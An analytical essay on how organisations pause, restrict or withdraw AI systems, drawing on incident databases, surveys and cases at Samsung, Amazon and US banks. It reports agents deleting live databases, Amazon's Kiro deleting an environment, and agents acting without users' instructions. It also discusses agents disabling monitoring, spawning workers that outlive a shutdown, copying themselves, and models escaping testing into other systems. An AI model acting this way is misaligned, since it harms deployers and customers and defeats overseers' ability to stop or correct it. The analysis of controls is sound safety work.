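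This is a fair criticism of any claim that disempowerment is the natural end point of current trends, but it's less convincing as reassurance. Kulveit and colleagues do discuss resistance, and argue that companies growing rich from AI will use their wealth to weaken it. Both papers rely on theory and historical analogy, which can't show how strong the resistance will be or whether it will come in time. A public backlash might also lead organisations to drop the most visible AI systems and keep the most dangerous ones.

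### Stopping an agent too late

The illustration in the previous section split harm into a part that grows until somebody stops the system and a part that nobody can undo. The third objection is that nearly all the harm from capable agents may fall in the second part. If the retailer's agent can erase the customer database in ten seconds and there is no backup, noticing after six minutes instead of six hours does not reduce the loss.

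*Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) reviews cases in which agents deleted a company's live database, a safety director's emails and a user's home directory. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026), a study of failures by coding agents, found data loss in 31.1% of the incidents it analysed and damage to a system's functioning in 75.1%. It concludes that autonomous agents "rarely fail safely". The study looked only at incidents, so these percentages do not show how often agents fail. Small mistakes that somebody quietly corrected are also less likely to have been reported.

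An agent might also hinder an attempt to stop it. Even without malice or a wish to survive, an agent that is trying to finish a task may treat an interruption as an obstacle. It might disable a monitoring program that slows it down, or pass work to other agents that keep running after it stops. In 2023, O'Brien and colleagues warned that advanced models may evade ordinary monitoring. They also described a hypothetical case in which a model copies itself to other computers, where its developer would probably have no control over it.

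Automatic circuit breakers can halt a surge in refunds, but not a single disastrous command. An organisation has to guard against such a command beforehand, by keeping a backup, imposing a delay or denying the agent permission to delete anything. The objection is therefore partly right, because withdrawal cannot prevent sudden and irreversible damage. But it can stop the same agent from causing that damage again, and it still limits the many harms that accumulate slowly.

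If an agent might interfere with attempts to stop it, the usual solution is to keep the controls out of its reach. For example, an organisation can revoke the agent's key from a separate account. This works only if the agent has no other key and cannot obtain one, so it becomes less reliable as agents get better at breaking into computer systems.

Firms that would rather repair an agent than remove it have the same problem, because an agent that could get round a shutdown could presumably also get round narrower permissions.

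### The firm that stops alone

Suppose the retailer and its main rival discover the same fault in similar agents. Pausing would cost either of them €30,000 for the fallback. Carrying on would cost either of them an expected €50,000 in errors and compensation. If only one of them pauses, customers who dislike waiting move to the other, and €40,000 of profit goes with them. The retailer's results, again with invented figures, would be:

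| | Rival pauses | Rival carries on |
|---|---|---|
| **Retailer pauses** | −€30,000 | −€70,000 |
| **Retailer carries on** | −€10,000 | −€50,000 |

The retailer loses less by carrying on, whatever the rival does. The rival faces the same choice, so both carry on and lose €50,000, although both would have been better off if both had paused. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Hila finds the same structure in decisions about whether to check an AI system's work. Each person may sensibly save time by trusting the system, but if nearly everyone does, shared standards of accuracy decline.

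O'Brien and colleagues point out that a cautious developer bears the cost of withdrawing a model while less cautious ones pick up its customers. Developers rushing to compete may also play down risks before release and tell themselves that they can always withdraw the model later, so the option of withdrawal can make a dangerous release more likely. Collingridge also counted competition among the obstacles to changing course. As Genus and Stirling explain, rivals can become so occupied with perfecting one technology that they stop exploring alternatives, which leaves everyone with fewer fallbacks.

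With these figures, however, the dilemma arises only if the fault would cost each firm between €30,000 and €70,000. Above that range, the retailer should pause whatever its rival does, and below it, neither firm gains from pausing. But a firm tends to count only the harm it will have to pay for. If a fault costs customers €200,000 and the retailer €50,000, the retailer will probably consider only the €50,000. Fines or compensation could change that, and a rule could make both firms pause together.

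O'Brien and colleagues suggest that developers share information about dangerous models and perhaps pool the losses from withdrawal, as shipowners do through mutual insurance clubs. Competition matters less for a public hospital or a tax office, because it will not lose its users to a rival within a week.

### Where the views part

Supporters and critics of withdrawal disagree on six questions:

1. **Do organisations withdraw AI because it is unsafe?** They may have other motives, such as cost, poor results or politics, and then their withdrawals say little about safety.
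2. **Is restricting an AI tool enough after an incident?** Firms that blame permissions need their repairs to last.
3. **Can an organisation remove a system it depends on?** Collingridge's dilemma predicts great difficulty, and the Pentagon's removal of Claude offers a test.
4. **Do contracts and procurement rules let the customer stop?** A deployer may want to pause and find that it has no right to, or that its vendor has no duty to help.
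5. **Do regulators make organisations able to stop?** Common rules could ease the competition problem, provided that they require working fallbacks and not merely plans.
6. **Does withdrawal work on more capable systems?** The answer depends on how quickly an agent can do lasting damage, and on whether the means of stopping it stay out of its reach.

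## Do organisations withdraw AI because it is unsafe?

If organisations regularly switch off AI systems that hurt people, withdrawal already works as a safety measure to some extent, and the main task is to make it faster. But if they mostly switch systems off because of cost or poor results, a harmful system that makes money may well stay in use.

An organisation may withdraw an AI system because it is unsafe or because it loses money, and the two motives are hard to separate. If a retailer's agent pays refunds it shouldn't, the retailer might stop it only to avoid losing money. A better test is a fault that hurts only other people, such as an agent that saves the retailer money by wrongly refusing refunds.

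### Abandoned systems in the public record

*To Build or Not to Build?* (Chappidi and Singh, 2026) is the broadest recent attempt to find out why organisations abandon AI systems. Chappidi and Singh started with the AIAAIC Repository, a crowdsourced public database of incidents and controversies involving AI and other algorithms, which held 2,109 entries in October 2025. One column describes how the developer or deployer responded. They searched it for 13 words such as "suspension", "scrapped" and "withdrawal", and found 143 entries. After reading the details, they kept 91 cases of abandonment, dating from 2016 to 2025. In 77 of these, the system was already in use.

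They then coded the factors behind each decision, allowing several per case. Ethical concerns figured in 81 cases and stakeholder feedback, mostly public anger or expert criticism, in 48. Legal or regulatory concerns figured in 38, and development problems, usually poor performance, in 26. Lack of resources appeared in only four. (The paper's summary table gives slightly different counts for some factors, such as 45 for stakeholder feedback, but the order of the top four is the same.)

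"Ethical concerns" is a broader category than safety. Of the 81 cases, half involved bias or discrimination concerns and half involved privacy or security concerns, with some overlap. The category can also include job losses and environmental damage.

These figures can't show how often harm is the reason for withdrawal in general, because a system normally gets into the database by causing a controversy. Suppose, in a hypothetical case, that organisations withdraw 1,000 systems, 100 because they harmed people and 900 for other reasons. If the database includes 80 of the harmful systems and only nine of the others, harm will account for 90% of the withdrawals in the database but only 10% of all withdrawals. That 90% is almost the same as the real result of 81 out of 91 (89%). Chappidi and Singh also say that their source made the finding predictable.

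Organisations may also withdraw a system for reasons other than the concerns reported in the press. Critics had faulted Stanford's language model Alpaca for misinformation, but when the university withdrew it, a spokesperson cited maintenance costs.

The study also leaves out temporary pauses, because Chappidi and Singh excluded systems that their owners later reinstated or only updated. They mention Uber, which suspended its self-driving cars in one city and carried on in another, and HireVue, which removed facial analysis from its job-screening software but kept the software. The 52 exclusions also include entries that didn't concern an AI system, so 52 is not a count of pauses. A six-hour pause like the one the retailer considered, followed by a repair and a restart, would not be in the sample.

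The 91 cases make up about 4% of the database, but the true share of incidents that led to a withdrawal may be higher, because databases often don't record what the organisation did. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) looked at a different collection, the AI Incident Database, whose editors tag official responses from developers and deployers. Only 3.4% of the reports submitted since the tagging began carry the tag. The tagged reports cover 48 incidents, and some of them describe the reactions of victims or legislators instead. Both databases may also miss withdrawals that companies don't announce.

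### Projects that never reached the news

Chappidi and Singh also surveyed practitioners to find less public cases, recruiting them through LinkedIn, Slack, mailing lists and workshops. After they removed people with no relevant role, 28 respondents remained. These respondents described 12 abandoned projects and five that they thought their organisation should have abandoned but didn't.

The reasons were very different from those in the incident database. Development problems were a factor in 14 of these 17 projects, and resource shortages and organisational problems in nine each. Ethical concerns were a factor in three and legal concerns in one. Some teams could not get reliable data to check their model against, and others realised that buying a tool would be cheaper than building one.

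This evidence does not show that harm matters less than the public record suggests. Respondents reported that only one of the 12 projects, a chatbot for people applying for public assistance, was abandoned at the deployment stage. Most of the others never had users who could be harmed. The survey therefore differs from the database both in how the cases came to light and in how far the systems had got, and 28 volunteers are too few to separate the effects of these differences.

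The five projects that continued are perhaps more worrying. One respondent had warned a client that a system for extracting details from leases might invent them, but the client "favored an AI-integrated solution first". Most respondents also said their organisation had no set process for deciding whether to go ahead with an AI system. Without one, an employee who sees a danger may have nobody to report it to.

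### How a complaint becomes a shutdown

Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues (2024), in *The Fall of an Algorithm*, studied what happens between the discovery of a harm and the decision to stop. They chose 40 algorithms that critics had wanted abandoned, 24 of which had been dropped in at least one place. From news articles, court documents and other public material, they built a timeline for each and identified six phases:

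1. **Discovery:** people learn that the system exists, or that it does harm.
2. **Diagnosis:** critics gather evidence, for instance by testing the system or requesting official records.
3. **Dissemination:** they publicise it.
4. **Dialogue:** the owner answers, which may mean denying everything.
5. **Decision:** the owner repairs the system, leaves it alone or abandons it, or a court or legislature forces it to stop.
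6. **Death:** the owner moves away from the system, and people seek redress for what it did.

The phases can repeat, and some cases skip one or more. Many owners tried a repair before giving up.

Johnson and colleagues define abandonment as stopping because of actual or potential harm, so their study can't show how common that motive is. They also picked cases with enough documentation to study, so 24 out of 40 isn't a success rate. The timelines do show how much depended on outside pressure. Oregon's human services department spent four years piloting a tool for predicting child maltreatment, then decided to halt it two weeks after an Associated Press story. Consumer products were abandoned faster than systems that organisations used on people who didn't know about them. When only a court could stop a system, abandonment took much longer, often years. In Idaho, lawyers for people whose care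 an algorithm had cut spent 2,000 hours and over $40,000 on expert advice to get a settlement.

Most owners who abandoned a system did so by choice, and the few who explained themselves publicly tended to name harm as a main reason. These explanations are weak evidence of motive, because a company that drops a product under pressure has an incentive to present the decision as principled. Johnson and colleagues suspect that shareholders and financial forecasts also influenced these decisions in ways that public sources don't reveal. But managers may first learn of a harm from news coverage, so abandoning a system after a news story isn't necessarily cynical.

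Abandoning a system often protected fewer people than the announcement implied. In most of the cases where a system had been in use, the owner did not review its past decisions, although British exam boards did rescind all the grades an algorithm had assigned. Vendors also kept selling their systems elsewhere. After some American cities dropped the predictive policing company PredPol, dozens of others still had contracts with it.

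Governments have somewhat different motives from companies. In *Automating Public Services*, Redden, Brand and colleagues (2022) looked only at governments. They found 61 automated systems that public bodies in Australia, Canada, Europe, New Zealand and the United States had paused or cancelled. In 31 of the 61 cases, the system was already in operation. Unlike Chappidi and Singh, they counted pauses. They also counted 18 pre-emptive bans, mostly on facial recognition.

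| Factor in the decision | Number of the 61 cases |
|---|---|
| Government doubts about effectiveness | 31 |
| Criticism or protest by civil society | 26 |
| Critical media investigation | 24 |
| Legal action | 19 |
| Government concern about privacy, fairness or bias | 13 |
| Critical government review | 12 |
| Political intervention | 8 |
| Procurement or ownership problems | 6 |
| Other | 5 |
| Company stopped offering the system | 3 |

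A system can be useless without being dangerous, but in this field the two often coincide, so the top entry does not necessarily count against the safety explanation. Michigan's automated system for detecting benefit fraud, for example, wrongly accused thousands of people. The count of 31 therefore includes both officials who were worried about victims and officials who were worried about wasted money, and the list has no separate entry for cost.

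Organisations didn't always withdraw a system when they knew it was causing harm. Australia's automated debt recovery scheme, known as robodebt, ran for nearly four years despite government reviews, press coverage and legal challenges. Of the 31 systems already in operation, 18 ended because of government review or legal challenge.

Redden and colleagues gathered their cases in 2020 by asking experts and searching public documents, so they too were more likely to find controversial cases. Their list also predates today's AI agents, and some of the systems on it did fairly simple data matching. In these cases, people with no control over a system usually needed an outside ally to get it stopped, and I still expect that to be true of agents.

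### What Sinch asked

The largest survey of companies comes from Sinch, which sells communications infrastructure to businesses. Sinch's *The AI Production Paradox* (2026) reports that 74% of organisations with customer-facing AI agents had been forced to shut them down or roll them back. According to Sinch's *About “The AI Production Paradox” research* (2026), the respondents were 2,527 decision-makers at director level or above, in ten countries and in organisations with at least 1,000 employees. An outside panel company recruited them, and they answered in January 2026.

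Sinch's *Production is where the real story starts* (2026) asked whether a deployed agent had "ever been rolled back or shut down due to a governance failure".

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Yes, due to a leak of personal or other data | 30.7% |
| Yes, due to hallucination (false output) or brand risk | 20.8% |
| Yes, due to lack of auditability | 16.8% |
| Yes, for another governance reason | 5.9% |
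| No | 22.8% |
| Don't know | 3.0% |

The 74% figure covers only organisations that already had agents in use, which were 62% of the sample. It equals about 46% of all organisations surveyed. The trade publication Customer Experience Dive omitted this distinction when it reported that three-quarters of enterprises had rolled back or shut down an agent.

A bigger problem is that the answer options don't include cost. A manager whose company had switched off an agent because it was too expensive would have to answer "no" or stretch the meaning of "another governance reason". Customer Experience Dive also reported that a clear majority of rollbacks were due to governance failures, but the survey can't support this, because respondents were asked only about rollbacks of that kind.

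The question also groups very different events together. A company that went back to last week's version for an afternoon would answer "yes", and so would one that permanently shut down its agent. Because the question asks whether this has "ever" happened, one rollback in three years counts the same as one a month. Sinch screened out organisations that were neither using AI in customer communications nor planning to, so a company that had given up on it altogether would not be in the sample.

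The survey is still useful evidence that companies don't stop using AI only to save money. Data leaks and false statements to customers are real safety problems, and about half of the respondents with agents in use said that one of these, or a risk to the brand, had led their organisation to pull back an agent at least once.

### Why companies with mature guardrails report more rollbacks

The rollback rate was 81% among organisations that described their guardrails, the controls that keep an agent within limits, as fully mature. Sinch's preferred explanation is that these companies' monitoring detects failures that others miss. Greg Carlucci, an analyst at the advisory company Gartner, told Customer Experience Dive that the high rate was almost a positive, because companies were testing and learning.

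Sinch's *The visibility gap that's dividing leaders* (2026) offers some support for this. Rollbacks were reported by 78% of technical leaders, compared with 69% of leaders in areas such as marketing and finance. This suggests that people closer to the system hear about more rollbacks, but it doesn't show whether monitoring reveals more faults.

Respondents also judged for themselves whether their guardrails were "fully mature", and their answers varied with rank. In healthcare, 36% of top executives said their guardrails were fully mature, compared with 18% of directors and managers. Some of the gap between 74% and 81% may therefore come from differences in who answered.

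Another possibility is that companies with mature guardrails run more agents and so have more chances to roll one back. If every agent has the same independent chance *p* of a rollback, a company with *n* agents has a chance of 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ of at least one. Raising that chance from 74% to 81% requires only about 23% more agents, even if all the companies manage their agents equally well.

Sinch's figures are only partly consistent with this. In financial services, each step up in guardrail maturity doubled the likelihood of being at the most advanced level of deployment, which suggests that maturity and scale increase together. But the sector's rollback rate was 69%, below the average. In Latin America, 63% of organisations had agents in use, almost the same as the global figure, but 82% had rolled one back. Neither comparison is conclusive, because a company counts as having agents in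 use whether it has one or fifty.

The question covers any rollback at any time, so some companies may have built good guardrails only after a bad incident, the reverse of the order the comparison suggests. Sinch doesn't discuss this possibility, which seems to me at least as likely as the other explanations.

A rollback doesn't necessarily mean that governance has failed, because good governance should also lead a company to withdraw an agent that goes wrong. A low rollback rate can mean that a company is leaving faulty agents running. In Sinch's own release, its chief product officer, Daniel Morris, came close to saying that governance doesn't work, arguing that if it were the fix, the most mature teams would roll back less. But he told the press that higher rollback rates reflect better monitoring and control.

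Morris and Sinch argue that the real problem is unreliable infrastructure, and Sinch sells communications infrastructure. Their main statistical support is a correlation of 0.52 between satisfaction with communications infrastructure and confidence in deploying AI. But Sinch also found that 75% of confident respondents had been through a rollback, nearly the same share as everyone else. If confidence isn't associated with fewer rollbacks, the correlation can't show that better infrastructure would prevent them.

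The published figures are not enough to rule out any of these explanations. The seven-point gap is also small compared with geographic differences. In France, 90% of organisations with agents reported a rollback, while in North America 63% did. I would not use the 81% as evidence for or against governance.

### Projects dropped for cost

Companies may also abandon AI projects because of cost. Chappidi and Singh's sources on projects that were too expensive to build include a 2024 Gartner forecast that companies would abandon 30% of generative AI projects after the proof of concept, an early trial of whether an idea works, by the end of 2025. They also cite a report that only 16% of AI initiatives have spread across a whole enterprise, though an initiative can stay small without anyone dropping it.

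Gartner (2026) has since predicted that by 2027, 40% of enterprises will "demote or decommission" autonomous agents already in use because of governance gaps that they discover only after incidents. Demoting here means giving an agent less autonomy, so the 40% figure combines restriction with withdrawal.

The 30% and 40% figures do not show that safety has overtaken cost, because the 30% is a share of projects and the 40% is a share of enterprises. A large enterprise that demotes one agent out of 200 counts as much towards the 40% as one that demotes them all. Both figures are also predictions by a company that sells advice on the subject, not measurements of what organisations did.

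The forecasts fit a simple pattern in which companies stop trials because of cost and withdraw systems already in use because of harm. During a trial, there are few customers to hurt, and the main question is whether the system is worth paying for. Once an agent is in use, the company has already spent much of the money, and the agent can do damage in many more ways. Chappidi and Singh's two sets of cases show the same pattern, but this could be a result of how they found the cases.

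In Sinch's *Investing in trust isn't enough* (2026), 37% of respondents named trust, security and governance as the biggest barrier to getting the results they wanted from AI agents, while 7% named budget and 2% named an unclear business case. The figures are limited evidence about cost, because the survey did not include companies that had abandoned such agents over cost and had no plans to try again.

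A cost problem can also become a safety problem. Chappidi and Singh describe an Italian algorithm for assigning teachers to schools that was abandoned because a lack of technical expertise made it impossible to evaluate. An organisation that can't afford to test an agent properly may record the decision to drop it as a budget matter, even though the decision also keeps an untested system from reaching the public.

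### What data would settle the question

Most of all, researchers lack a list of systems drawn up before anyone knows which will fail. Redden and colleagues recommend that governments keep public registers of their automated systems, as Amsterdam and Helsinki were already doing at the time. If a register keeps entries for withdrawn systems, researchers can follow every system on it, not only the notorious ones. Companies are unlikely to publish anything similar, but a regulator or an insurer could collect the information from them in confidence.

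Each stop would then need a record of its type. The classification of responses to real incidents in *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) is a starting point, since it separates withdrawing or disabling a system from limiting who may use it and for what. Adding the date the system came back, if it did, would capture the pauses that Chappidi and Singh had to leave out.

The record should also include when the organisation learned of the fault, who was being harmed, whether the system was profitable and whether outsiders knew about the fault. Researchers could then study the most important cases, which are profitable systems with a serious fault that harms other people and that nobody outside has noticed. Safety is a real motive if organisations stop these systems about as readily as they stop unprofitable or notorious ones. If they stop them only after a journalist enquires or someone sues,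 journalists and courts are providing most of the protection.

To investigate the puzzle about mature guardrails, Sinch or anyone else could ask companies how many agents they run, when they introduced their controls, how long each fault went unnoticed, and how many customers it affected. If better detection explains the puzzle, companies with mature guardrails should have more rollbacks per agent but fewer customers affected by each fault. If they just run more agents, they should have about as many rollbacks per agent as other companies.

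## Is restricting an AI tool enough after an incident?

In the retailer's invented figures, restricting the agent was by far the cheapest response if it removed most of the harm. Samsung, Amazon and several large US banks also restricted AI tools after an incident, either their own or somebody else's, and none of them gave up AI. It is much harder to find out whether their restrictions removed the harm.

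### Samsung's ban on outside chatbots

In March 2023, the semiconductor division of Samsung Electronics began letting engineers use ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. Within about three weeks, according to the business magazine Economist Korea, staff had entered confidential material three times. Two engineers pasted in source code to fix or improve it, and a third employee submitted a meeting record to turn it into minutes. The chatbot completed the tasks, but the text was now on another company's computers and Samsung could not retrieve it.

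Samsung first capped each prompt at 1,024 bytes, or about 170 words of English. This limited how much anyone could leak at once, but a short piece of valuable code would still fit. In early May, Bloomberg reported that management had barred generative AI tools from company computers, tablets and phones, and from internal networks. Staff could still use chatbots on their own devices, but Samsung threatened to dismiss anyone who entered company information. The ban was strictly a pause, since Samsung said in its memo that it was temporary until the company could offer a secure way to use such tools.

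Samsung presented its replacement six months later, in November 2023. Gauss, its own family of models, included a coding assistant for staff. A year later, Samsung said that about 60% of software developers in its consumer devices division used the assistant regularly. In October 2025, its affiliate Samsung SDS agreed to sell ChatGPT's business version to Korean companies, but the agreement doesn't show what Samsung's own engineers may use.

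This suited the problem, which was confidential text leaving the company. An engineer who pastes the same code into an internal model leaks nothing to outsiders. Few deployers could build their own model, but the retailer could now get much of the same protection by running a downloaded one.

### Amazon's coding tools

The Amazon case is more complicated because the company disputes both what caused the incidents and what it did about them. According to GeekWire, four people told the Financial Times that the first incident happened in mid-December 2025, after engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud computing division, let an AI coding agent called Kiro make changes to a system. They said Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours.

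In its February 2026 reply, Amazon acknowledged an interruption but called it extremely limited. It affected only Cost Explorer, a tool customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of 39 geographic regions, and no customer asked about it. Tech Brew's *A vibe check for AI coding* was therefore wrong to report that Kiro took down AWS for 13 hours.

Amazon blamed this outage on misconfigured access controls rather than AI. A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that the outages were "small but entirely foreseeable", because engineers had let the agent work without human intervention. These accounts are compatible, since Kiro may have chosen to delete the environment and the faulty permissions may have allowed it to.

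The newspaper also reported a second incident involving AI tools. Amazon called the claim that this incident affected AWS "entirely false", and a spokesperson later told GeekWire that it had happened elsewhere in Amazon. The denial was therefore about which division was involved, not whether AI had contributed.

After the December interruption, Amazon made peer review mandatory for access to production, the live systems that customers use. It announced no limit on Kiro itself.

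The next outages were in Amazon's retail business, whose website had four high-severity incidents in one week in March 2026, according to *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026). In the longest, on March 5, shoppers lost access to checkout, prices and account information for six hours. *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026) adds that more than 22,000 users reported problems to the tracking site Downdetector, and that Amazon at first attributed the outage to "a software code deployment".

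Managers discussed the incidents at a weekly meeting on March 10. An internal document for the meeting originally listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents since the third quarter of 2025. Somebody deleted the reference before the meeting, according to the Financial Times, which saw both versions. The deletion is suspicious, but it doesn't establish the cause, since the claim may have been deleted because it was wrong. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge, acknowledged in a note to staff that safeguards for generative AI were not fully established. He promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shopping site.

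In its March statement, Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon said the cause was "unrelated to AI" because its systems had let an engineering team's error spread further than it should have. This is a rather narrow idea of a cause, since the tool's bad advice was one of the conditions for the outage, even if better safeguards would have contained the damage.

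Taking away the tool's permissions would have made no difference in this incident, because the tool was acting as an assistant and the engineer caused the damage using their own permissions. A useful restriction would have had to limit what engineers could change without a second opinion, or which documents the tool could use.

The Financial Times reported that Amazon would introduce a restriction of the first kind, requiring junior and mid-level engineers to get a more senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. Amazon denied this. It said it had updated its internal guidance but had introduced no new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools.

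Business Insider then reported, citing internal documents, that Amazon had begun a 90-day "code safety reset". According to NDTV, the reset covered 335 "Tier-1" systems, whose failure directly affects shoppers, and required engineers to document each change and get two reviews before deploying it. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* reports both the reset and Amazon's denial of the approval rule. Both can be accurate if the reset applied to all changes to these systems, not only AI-assisted ones.

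A rule that applies whether or not engineers used AI is also easier to enforce. If only AI-assisted changes needed a senior engineer's approval, engineers in a hurry would have a reason not to mention that they used AI.

Extra reviews help only if reviewers read the code. *An AI agent destroyed this coder’s entire database* (Nolan, 2026) quotes an anonymous Amazon engineer who said people were becoming so reliant on AI that "essentially they stop reviewing the code altogether". Suppose one careful reviewer misses 40% of faults. Two such reviewers working independently would miss only 16%. But if each assumes the other will do the work, and so misses 70%, together they would miss 49%, which is worse than one careful reviewer.

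Amazon's engineers kept using AI throughout. In October 2026, the company published a memo to them by Terkowitz (2026), *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*. Terkowitz predicts that AI will be "at the center of software engineering practice" and urges anyone not yet using it to start as soon as possible. Terkowitz also admits that some teams had tracked how much staff used AI tools, and that treating such numbers as targets could raise costs and make software more complex. An engineer under pressure to use more AI and to review every change twice will probably neglect one of the two, and the reviews are easier to skimp on.

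### US banks and two kinds of agent

In October 2026, US banks were restricting their customers' AI agents. A customer might give an agent a bank username and password and ask it to pay a bill, although most banks require people to log in themselves. Sources told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that some agents had contacted call centres or appeared to act without their users' instructions. Many banks could not tell whether a customer had asked for a particular action.

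Mills reports that Morgan Stanley began blocking these agents, while JPMorgan, Bank of America and Citi restricted them. *Why Major Banks Are Reining in Agentic AI* (Daly, 2026) includes Wells Fargo among the banks that have blocked or restricted them. A Morgan Stanley spokesperson said the bank hadn't observed "rogue AI agents accessing our platforms", so its block may have been a precaution.

Most banks had authorised read-only access or were moving towards it, and they already grant it to budgeting apps such as Quicken. Andrew Shikiar, who runs the FIDO Alliance, an authentication standards body, told Daly that limits or blocks were the right decision until agents carry verifiable credentials showing who authorised them and what they are allowed to do. His argument is sound, although his organisation is developing such standards, so he has an interest in the answer. However, a bank can't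 reliably block an agent it can't recognise, and an agent that logs in with a customer's password looks much like the customer. A block therefore mostly catches agents that make no effort to hide. Read-only access gives agents' makers a reason to identify them openly.

BNN Bloomberg's *Some U.S. banks tighten AI-agent controls on concern about models escaping safeguards* (2026), a Reuters report from November, describes how banks limited the systems their own agents can reach, the credentials the agents hold and how long they can keep working. The banks were reacting to incidents in which experimental OpenAI models escaped from testing and entered other organisations' systems. No bank had suffered such an incident, according to The News International's *S banks go on the defensive for tighter controls against AI agents* (2026), which retells the same report. Some of the controls already existed,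 and banks had tested or extended them.

Two of these measures were designed for agents that might interfere with their own supervision. Banks were moving activity records out of agents' reach so that agents could not alter them. They were also reviewing kill switches that would disconnect a faulty agent and identify any processes it had started.

One source said that banks were testing backup processes for loan processing, fraud detection and financial-crime reviews, in case they had to shut an agent down. A bank with a working fallback can restrict an agent first and still withdraw it if the restriction fails. Another source said the incidents had discouraged banks from adopting the latest models, which suggests that some banks restricted AI by not starting to use new models. The evidence is thin because all of this comes from a few unnamed people, and several details rest on a single source.

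### Staff restored at Commonwealth Bank

In July 2025, the Commonwealth Bank of Australia said it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot to answer calls. The bank said the bot had reduced calls by about 2,000 a week. The staff's union disputed this and took the case to Australia's workplace tribunal. The union said calls were increasing, and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones.

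In August, about a month after the announcement, the bank reversed the cuts and apologised. It admitted that it had not properly considered all the relevant factors and that the jobs were not redundant. The staff could keep their roles, move to others or leave. The bank did not announce that it was withdrawing the bot.

The bank could reverse its decision easily because the people who used to do the work were still available.

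Klarna, a Swedish payments company, went further, saying in 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. In May 2025, its chief executive told Bloomberg that too much emphasis on cost had lowered quality. The company kept the assistant but began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a human. At both companies the problem was too few people rather than a dangerous act by the AI, so restricting the AI's permissions would not have helped.

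### The cases compared

| Case | What happened | Who decided, and how fast | What the organisation cut back | What replaced it | Did use resume? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung, 2023 | Staff put confidential text into ChatGPT | Management, within about two months | Outside chatbots on company devices and networks | Its own models, after six months | Yes, with its own models |
| Amazon's cloud division, December 2025 | A 13-hour interruption involving Kiro | The company, by February 2026 | Access to live systems without peer review | Checks by colleagues | It never stopped |
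| Amazon's retail site, March 2026 | Four severe incidents in a week | Retail technology managers, within days | Reportedly, changes to 335 systems without two reviews | Checks by colleagues | It never stopped |
| US banks, customers' agents | Agents logged in as customers | Each bank, on an unknown timescale | Agents' access to accounts | Read-only access, or customers logging in themselves | Partly |
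| US banks, own agents | Incidents at technology firms | Each bank, within months | Credentials, running time and reach | Backup processes, still in testing | It never stopped |
| Commonwealth Bank, 2025 | The bot did not cover the work of 45 staff | The bank, under union pressure, in about a month | The job cuts | The same staff | It never stopped |

Samsung was the only one of these organisations to stop using a tool before it had a replacement. It could do so because its engineers had been using ChatGPT for only a few weeks. Amazon could hardly have done the same in March 2026 without slowing work across the company.

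These are large companies that attracted press coverage, so they may not be typical. A smaller firm may have no second engineer to review changes, or no engineers at all, so it might have to withdraw a tool that Amazon could restrict.

### Do bans drive use out of sight?

Samsung's engineers could still use AI tools on their own phones. Critics of bans argue that staff keep using the tools in secret, so their employer cannot see what they enter or help them use the tools safely.

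The strongest evidence that people evade a ban comes from a national block in Italy. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered a halt to ChatGPT's processing of Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked Italian users for about four weeks. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky (2023) tracked the coding output of more than 8,000 professional users of the software platform GitHub in Italy and other European countries. Italian output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. Use of tools for getting round internet blocks rose significantly, according to data on web searches and on Tor, a network that hides users' locations.

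Some of that recovery may have come from developers managing without ChatGPT. An employer's ban also differs from a government's, because an employer can dismiss people but can't control their phones. Still, the study compares behaviour before and after a ban, which surveys of shadow AI generally don't.

In a 2025 survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, almost half of employees admitted to using AI in ways that broke company policy, and more than half said they had hidden their use of it. But only about two in five said their employer had a policy on generative AI, so much of the hidden use can't be a reaction to a ban. An October 2025 survey of UK employees by Microsoft, which sells workplace AI tools, found that 71% had used unapproved consumer AI tools at work. Asked why, 41% said they were used to the tools from their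 private lives, and 28% said their employer offered no approved alternative.

Records of what people do are better evidence than surveys. Netskope, a security company that monitors traffic between its customers' networks and online services, reported in January 2026 that 47% of the people using generative AI at those companies did so through personal accounts, down from 78% a year earlier. The share using accounts managed by their employer rose from 25% to 62%. This suggests that staff will move to an approved tool if they have one, as Samsung's developers apparently did. But the same employers may also have blocked more personal accounts, so the figures can't separate the effect of providing an approved tool from that of a ban.

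A ban may still be worthwhile even if some staff keep using the tool secretly. Suppose 100 of the retailer's staff paste customer complaints into a chatbot, and after a ban, 70 stop and 30 continue on their phones. The ban still reduces leaks unless each hidden user leaks more than about 3.3 times as much as before. That could happen if people switch from a business account to a free one that keeps their data, but it is a strong assumption.

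The objection is weaker for agents. An employee can secretly ask a chatbot for advice on a private phone, but an agent needs access to the company's systems to change anything in them, and the company can refuse that access. The exception is an agent that uses an employee's login. Banks are studying how to detect this, according to The News International. Without such detection, a ban would offer limited protection.

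The evidence supports banning a particular tool when the company offers a usable replacement at about the same time. There is little support for a long ban on all AI assistants. Staff can easily evade such a ban, and it leaves managers knowing less about what staff do.

### Did incidents fall?

None of these organisations has published figures showing that incidents fell because of a restriction. The banks had had no incidents of their own, at least with their internal agents, so their count could not fall. At Samsung, leaks through company devices presumably stopped once the company blocked the chatbots, but leaks through private phones would not appear in its records.

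The retail outages of March 2026 came after Amazon said AWS had improved its safeguards, but they happened in another part of the company, so they don't show that those safeguards failed. Fewer outages on the retail site after the reset wouldn't by themselves show that the reset worked.

Companies usually introduce restrictions after an unusually bad period, which tends to be followed by a better one anyway. Suppose a website averages one severe incident a week, and the incidents are unrelated, as Amazon said its own were. By chance alone, it would have four or more in a single week about once a year. The following week would have one on average, so incidents would typically fall by at least 75% even if managers did nothing.

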